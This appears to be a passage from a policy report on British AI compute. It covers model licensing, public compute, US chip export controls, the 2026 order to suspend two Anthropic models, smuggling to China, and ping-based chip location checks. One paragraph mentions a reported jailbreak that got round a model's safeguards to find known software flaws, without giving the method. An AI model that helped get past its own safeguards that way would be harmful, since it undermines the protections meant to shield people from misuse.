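The compute for the whole run costs £25 million, so the delay would add 29% to that cost. The obvious answer is to let developers apply before they book compute and to set a fixed deadline for the decision.

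A licence can also affect foreign companies, which AIRR cannot. A British training licence would affect hardly any companies, but a release licence would apply to any company that wanted British customers. The EU's rules already apply in this way to companies that want European customers. Companies could respond by keeping models out of Britain, and GovAI's research on delayed releases suggests that some would. Britain has less bargaining power than the EU because its market is smaller. It could reduce the problem by accepting safety evidence that a company had already prepared for the EU.

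Neither a licence nor a public supercomputer would stop people in Britain from downloading a Chinese open-weight model. The American framework has the same limitation. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, says in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that it "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". A British licence would not cover criminals, but it could still bind the companies that sell services built on such a model, which would cover hospitals and banks.

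Public compute is better than licensing for small developers because it gives them something they need. The most they can hope for from licensing is an exemption, which a high compute threshold provides. The 8-billion-parameter model described earlier, which could be trained with a Sovereign AI grant, used about a fourteenth of the compute at the European threshold.

Exemptions can also put exempt developers at a disadvantage. Nolan reports that some American open-source developers worry about being left out of the framework, because customers may prefer closed models that look "government-approved". A regulator could let any developer volunteer for a review, but it would then need enough staff to test small companies' models as promptly as large companies' models.

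Large companies can also turn licensing to their advantage, since they can afford lawyers and already know the officials. The American framework makes this worse because mostly large companies have read its rules, as Stan (2026) points out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. A new competitor can't prepare for a test without knowing the standard it must meet. OpenAI would find the federal law it proposes easier to comply with than 50 sets of state rules, though the law would also help smaller companies that operate across the country. Publishing the criteria would remove much of the large companies' advantage, and a threshold that exempts newcomers would remove more. Officials may still come to depend on the largest developers for technical knowledge. Public compute helps with this because researchers with their own machines can check what the companies tell the regulator.

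Politicians can abuse a licence as well. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warns that an administration able to block a company's revenue can extract concessions unrelated to safety. Conner gives the example of a president who lets one political party use a new model before an election and keeps it from the other. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any licence for model files should include free-speech protections, whether or not the files legally count as speech.

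Favouritism can affect public compute too, but it does less damage there. A developer that unfairly loses an AIRR competition can still rent GPUs from someone else, whereas one that is unfairly refused a licence cannot legally go ahead anywhere in the country. If Britain ever licenses large models, an independent regulator, rather than ministers, should decide individual applications. It should have a deadline and give written reasons, and developers should be able to appeal to a court before the model is out of date.

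## Export controls: deciding which countries get chips and models

A British licence for large models would apply only to companies that do business in Britain. The United States has much wider influence because American companies design most of the world's AI chips and own most of the leading models. It uses export controls to decide who gets these chips and models.

### How an export control works

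The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, keeps a list of controlled goods, software and technology. An exporter checks whether the combination of item, destination and buyer requires a licence and, if it does, applies to BIS. BIS usually approves applications that fall under a "presumption of approval" and refuses those under a "presumption of denial". When BIS decides case by case, the exporter can't be confident of either outcome.

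Whether an AI chip is on the list depends mainly on its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of each number in bits

Nvidia's H200 performs 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 15,832, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing Washington's new AI accelerator export rules*. It can perform twice as many 8-bit operations, so its score is the same at either precision. The H100 has the same score because the H200 differs from it mainly in memory.

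The controls also cover chips that never enter the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, American export law applies to a chip made abroad if its maker used certain American technology or software, or a factory whose major equipment was derived from them. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, and every advanced chip factory uses some American tools, so US officials can control a shipment from Taiwan to England. They can also control what the English buyer later does with the chips, including reselling them to another country.

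If a company in California shares controlled technology with a foreign employee, American law can treat that as an export to the employee's home country, even if the technology never leaves the United States.

### National quotas of computing power

The October 2022 US controls on sales to China set limits on a chip's speed and on how fast it could exchange data with other chips, so Nvidia made versions for China with slower links. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* dropped the data-exchange test, so slower links no longer kept a chip outside the controls.

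The Biden administration announced the far more ambitious AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, a week before it left office. The rule required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, but exempted some countries and set quotas for most of the others. *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a guide by the law firm Perkins Coie, sorts the countries into three tiers.

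Britain was in the top tier, with the United States and 17 other places, including Japan, Taiwan and Germany. A British company could buy as many chips as it liked for a British data centre after signing a declaration about how it would use them. China, Russia and the other countries under American arms embargoes were in the bottom tier, for which BIS would refuse export licences by default. Everyone else was in the middle tier, including 17 of the EU's 27 members.

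Each middle-tier country had a quota of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, according to the legal text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). In H100s or H200s, that is

790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 chips

The other limits convert the same way, and the results match the rounded numbers in the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

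| Limit outside the top tier | TPP | H100s or H200s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| National quota | 790 million | 50,000 |
| National quota after a security agreement with Washington | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| One approved company in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| The same company in 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

Small orders and chips that had arrived before 2025 did not count against the national quota. Chips for companies that the Bureau of Industry and Security had approved as secure were also exempt, according to its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*.

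The 5,000-GPU data centre in the north of England would not have needed a licence. A local company without approved status would have needed one to build the same centre in Brazil, and the chips would have used a tenth of Brazil's quota.

Fifty thousand chips is nine times as many as Isambard-AI has, but a fifteenth of the capacity of Meta's Prometheus site. At the speed assumed earlier, they could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in 58 days if they were all in one cluster. Perkins Coie estimates that such a run would use roughly double the training compute of the most advanced models of the time. A country could therefore have had enough chips to train an impressive model, but not enough to keep up with the leading companies' experiments or serve a large population.

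Every country in the middle tier had the same quota, so India could import no more than Iceland. India's national pool of 38,231 GPUs would have used about three-quarters of its quota if suppliers had bought them all under it and each GPU was as powerful as an H100.

The rule was much more generous to American cloud companies. An approved company had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States. It could put up to a quarter in countries outside the top tier, with no more than 7% in any one of them. A company with a million H100s could put 70,000 in Malaysia, which is more than Malaysia's whole national quota, or all 500,000 of its overseas chips in Britain, which was in the top tier.

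Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that these limits let American companies keep investing abroad while most of the world's computing power stayed in the United States and its closest partners. A middle-tier country could have hosted several hundred thousand chips if it let Amazon, Google and Microsoft own them. The quota seriously restricted governments that wanted compute under their own control, but had much less effect on those happy to rent it.

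*The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper from the American think tank CSIS, criticises the framework's effect on countries whose AI plans depended on buying more chips. Malaysia had been on course to have the world's third-largest data-centre industry by 2026. India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates also had large plans.

The rule would also have required a licence to export the files of any closed model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, though companies from the top tier could usually avoid this by storing the files securely. This included models trained abroad on controlled chips. If the British developer in the earlier example had trained a much larger model in England, American law would have governed who else could have the files. Open-weight models were exempt, and the threshold rose whenever a better open model appeared.

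The rule came closer to rationing the world's compute than anything another state has done, but it never had much practical effect. The Trump administration withdrew it on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) objected to the burden on American companies and the damage to relations with dozens of countries that the rule had "downgraded" to the second tier. BIS promised a replacement.

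### Sales to China and the rule of November 2026

In January 2026 the administration relaxed the controls on China itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case decisions for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is well within both limits. AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of 20,800, is just under the TPP limit.

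The conditions for a licence are strict. The exporter must show that American customers won't have to wait longer for their chips, and that the order won't take factory capacity from better chips. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment. The Chinese buyer must check who uses the chips remotely. Total shipments of a product to China can't exceed half the amount of that product American customers have received. That could still be a very large number of H200s, but it would not give China half of America's computing power, because American companies can also buy newer chips.

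Two months later, officials floated a replacement for the quota rule. According to Tom's Hardware's *New Commerce Department AI export rules could be seismic change for CSPs*, it would have simplified the procedure for shipments of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's newest chips and required large foreign buyers to commit to investing in American infrastructure. Even traditional allies would have faced a complicated process. The English data centre needs 5,000 chips, so Britain could have been worse off than under Biden's quotas.

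BIS has not adopted that plan. The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is mostly about China's access to chips in other countries. It closes the loophole that let China rent those chips remotely under the 2022 controls, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*.

An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million TPP, or about 760 H200s, with linked data centres counted as one. That many H200s could train the 8-billion-parameter model described earlier in 27 days, but the 200-billion-parameter model would take almost two years.

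The rule also covers a change of use. If the cloud company in the north of England rented 1,000 of its GPUs to a Chinese developer next year, it could need permission from the US government, even though the chips would stay in the same building. Data centres that already have large Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or stop serving them.

BIS also extended its licence requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the shipment. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) notes that BIS used a procedure usually meant for emergencies, which let it impose the rule before anyone could comment.

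The same rule formally repealed most of the old quota system, including the control on model files, but BIS kept the worldwide version of the foreign direct product rule. American officials therefore still have the authority to require a licence for advanced chips going from Taiwan to Britain.

The table shows how the position would have changed for a local company without approved status that wanted to buy 5,000 H200s for its own use.

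| Date | In Britain | In Malaysia | In China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quota rule as written, January 2025 | No licence, after a declaration | Licence, using a tenth of the national quota | Presumption of denial |
| After BIS stopped enforcing it, May 2025 | No licence | No licence | Presumption of denial |
| January 2026 | No licence | No licence | Case by case |
| December 2026 | No licence | Licence | Case by case |

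A Chinese-owned company in Britain or Malaysia would have needed a licence with or without the quota rule. In guidance issued in May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters that this requirement predated the rule and still applied after its withdrawal.

American policy now looks inconsistent. A Chinese company may be able to get H200s for a data centre in Beijing, but it needs a separate permission to rent 1,000 of them in Singapore. If the aim is to keep control of the compute, renting is safer than selling, because the Singapore operator could cut off a customer in minutes and nobody in Washington can easily switch off a chip in Beijing. BIS can, however, count the chips it licenses for China.

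### The order to withdraw two models

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals. The order covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that a complete shutdown was the only way to be sure of complying. A service with hundreds of millions of users can't quickly determine each user's nationality. In its guide *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they now need nationality checks.

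The directive did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had heard of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round Fable's safeguards. The company had seen a demonstration in which the method found a few minor, already known software flaws, and it said other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It argued that no developer can prevent every narrow jailbreak, so applying this standard generally would stop almost all new releases. It accepted that a government should be able to block an unsafe model, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

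Officials gave a different account. One told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with the vulnerabilities had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic had an interest in playing down the flaw, and the government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders can't tell whether the order was justified. Its breadth is easier to criticise. If the danger was that anyone could misuse Fable, American criminals posed a risk as well as foreign users such as British hospitals.

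By 15 June, Downing Street was lobbying the White House for a British exemption, according to *Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump* (Ingham, 2026). Two days later, *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026) reported the answer as "zero chance". The US Commerce Department allowed selected partners access on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Both models were available again on 1 July, nearly three weeks after the order.

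An exemption for the whole UK would have been awkward to enforce, because people in other countries could have tried to connect through British accounts. But the US government could have exempted a short list of British institutions, starting with the AI Security Institute.

Britain's status as a close ally had put it in the top tier for chips, but did very little to protect its access to Anthropic's AI in June. Key (2026), in *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain*, asked whether the country was ready to be cut out of the latest technology. Other commentators also warned against relying too heavily on American suppliers. Computer Weekly's *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition* (2026) argued that Britain couldn't rely on its allies and should improve funding for start-ups and build more of its own technology. Those measures are reasonable for the 2030s, but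 they would not have restored anyone's access in June.

The institute's position has since become less secure. In September the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had not offered the institute access to the next version, Mythos 5.1. Dacombe (2026) writes in *Britain can't ban its way to AI power* that the institute's early access has always depended on the goodwill of American companies, and that officials now suspect it depends on the US government too.

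### How far the controls have held China back

China has much less AI compute than the United States. Pilz and colleagues found about 75% of the computing performance in their dataset in the United States and 15% in China. The true shares are uncertain because the dataset is incomplete and Chinese owners are secretive. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. He had an interest in showing that the controls were working, but even a much higher figure would have been far below the 1.2 million H100-equivalents that Anthropic alone was using by December.

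Moonshot's suspension of new subscriptions in July is another sign that Chinese companies are short of compute, but smuggling eases the shortage. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). At about 1.25 kilowatts per H100, the power use of the Amazon cluster described earlier, this is roughly 1.2 million H100s, as much compute as Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. The estimate may well be too high or too low, since smugglers conceal their shipments. Even if the true figure is half as large, smuggling has supplied China with several times as many chips as Kessler thought Huawei could make in a year.

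Diversion generally involves a company in a third country that buys chips legally and passes them on, so export rules do little if BIS can't inspect the buyers. Officials are examining one such case in Singapore, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that Democrats in Congress want to know whether the Commerce Department mishandled it.

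The gap between the two countries' models is much smaller than the gap in chips. It was about four months in early 2026, judging by the best open-weight models, most of which are Chinese. The earlier formula for a fixed compute limit gives an idea of how large the gap ought to be. A developer with a fifth of the compute has to wait until methods become five times as efficient:

delay in years = log(5) ÷ log(yearly fall in compute needed)

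The delay would be a little over eight months if the compute needed falls tenfold a year, and almost 18 months if it falls threefold. The observed delay is only four months, so Chinese developers are doing better than expected from their share of chips. Smuggled and rented chips and the copying described earlier probably explain some of this.

The controls still have some value. Nobody knows how Chinese models would compare if Chinese companies could have bought all the chips they wanted, and those models might well have been level or ahead. The controls probably affect how many people and agents China can serve more than how good its best model is. But they will not give a government years of safety.

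Export controls also give Chinese companies a strong reason to buy from Huawei, which gains revenue and experience from the sales. This is the best argument for selling China chips like the H200. But Beijing wants a domestic industry anyway, as its spending on domestic compute shows, and would have little reason to abandon Huawei for a supplier that Washington could cut off again.

SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers delayed or cancelled in the first weeks after the November rule. It expects Chinese developers to train more at home and run finished models abroad. If so, the rule will move some training to where American officials can see less of it.

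### Chips that report their location

BIS could detect diversion much more easily if it could check where a chip was. The quota rule already required companies outside the top tier that wanted approved status to explain how they would prove that their chips had not moved, and it suggested measuring "ping times to nearby secure servers".

The method relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server times the round trip. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a thousandth of a second (a millisecond), and they have to go both ways, so

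greatest possible distance in kilometres = 100 × round trip in milliseconds

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 500 kilometres. It can't be in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 38 milliseconds. The owner can delay a reply, which makes the chip look further away, but can't make it arrive sooner than the speed of light allows. Anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake the reply from another machine, so the key has to be well protected.

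Real networks are slower than this, and congestion could make a chip seem to have moved when it hasn't. A late reply should therefore lead to an inspection rather than an automatic penalty. The test is also too imprecise to tell Singapore from southern Malaysia, but that hardly matters if the concern is chips going to China.

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2025, would require exporters to build some form of location check into advanced chips. It would not help locate many of the chips already smuggled, because their owners have no reason to install an update that adds the check. It also would not show who was using a chip remotely, which the November rule addresses.

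Location checks might persuade the United States to keep allowing unrestricted chip sales to Britain, because American officials could confirm that the chips were still there. But a hospital or intelligence agency might not want its machines answering regular messages from a foreign server. If the same feature could also disable the chips, the United States could shut down British data centres, a power that British ministers still lack. Britain should insist that location checks cannot disable chips, and preferably that a server in Britain carries them out.

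### Withholding chips and supplying them

Public compute adds capacity at home. An export control, which reduces capacity abroad, helps a university at home only if the chips that foreigners can't buy become cheaper or easier to get. The January rule on China is meant to ensure this by putting American customers first.

An export control costs the government very little, since BIS has to pay for lawyers and inspectors but not GPUs, and companies bear most of the cost in lost sales. The $12.58 billion in delayed or cancelled business is about £9.7 billion, nearly five times Britain's budget for public computing until 2030. Some of those contracts may still go ahead later, or the companies may sell to other customers instead.

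Any government with enough money can buy a supercomputer if someone will sell it the chips, but very few governments can block those sales. The United States can because Nvidia is American and chip factories use American tools. Taiwan has TSMC, the Netherlands has ASML, and Japan and South Korea make materials and memory that are hard to replace. Each could cause serious delays, though the United States has used this power most widely and has pressed the others to follow.

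Britain's main contribution to the chip supply chain is Arm, the Cambridge company whose designs are used in the processors that run alongside the GPUs in Isambard-AI. Ministers could restrict exports of those designs, but data centres can use other companies' processors, so the restriction would mostly hurt Arm. Britain could also stop companies from sending GPUs out of the country. That could help the United States enforce its export rules but would give Britain little power over anyone's AI.

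Britain's public compute depends on US export decisions. The 2030 target for the AI Research Resource (AIRR) is equivalent to about 114,000 H100s. Under the quota rule, Britain could have ordered them all because it was in the top tier. A middle-tier country would have been limited to 50,000 chips, or 100,000 if it had signed a security agreement with the US, which would still have left it about 14,000 short of the same target.
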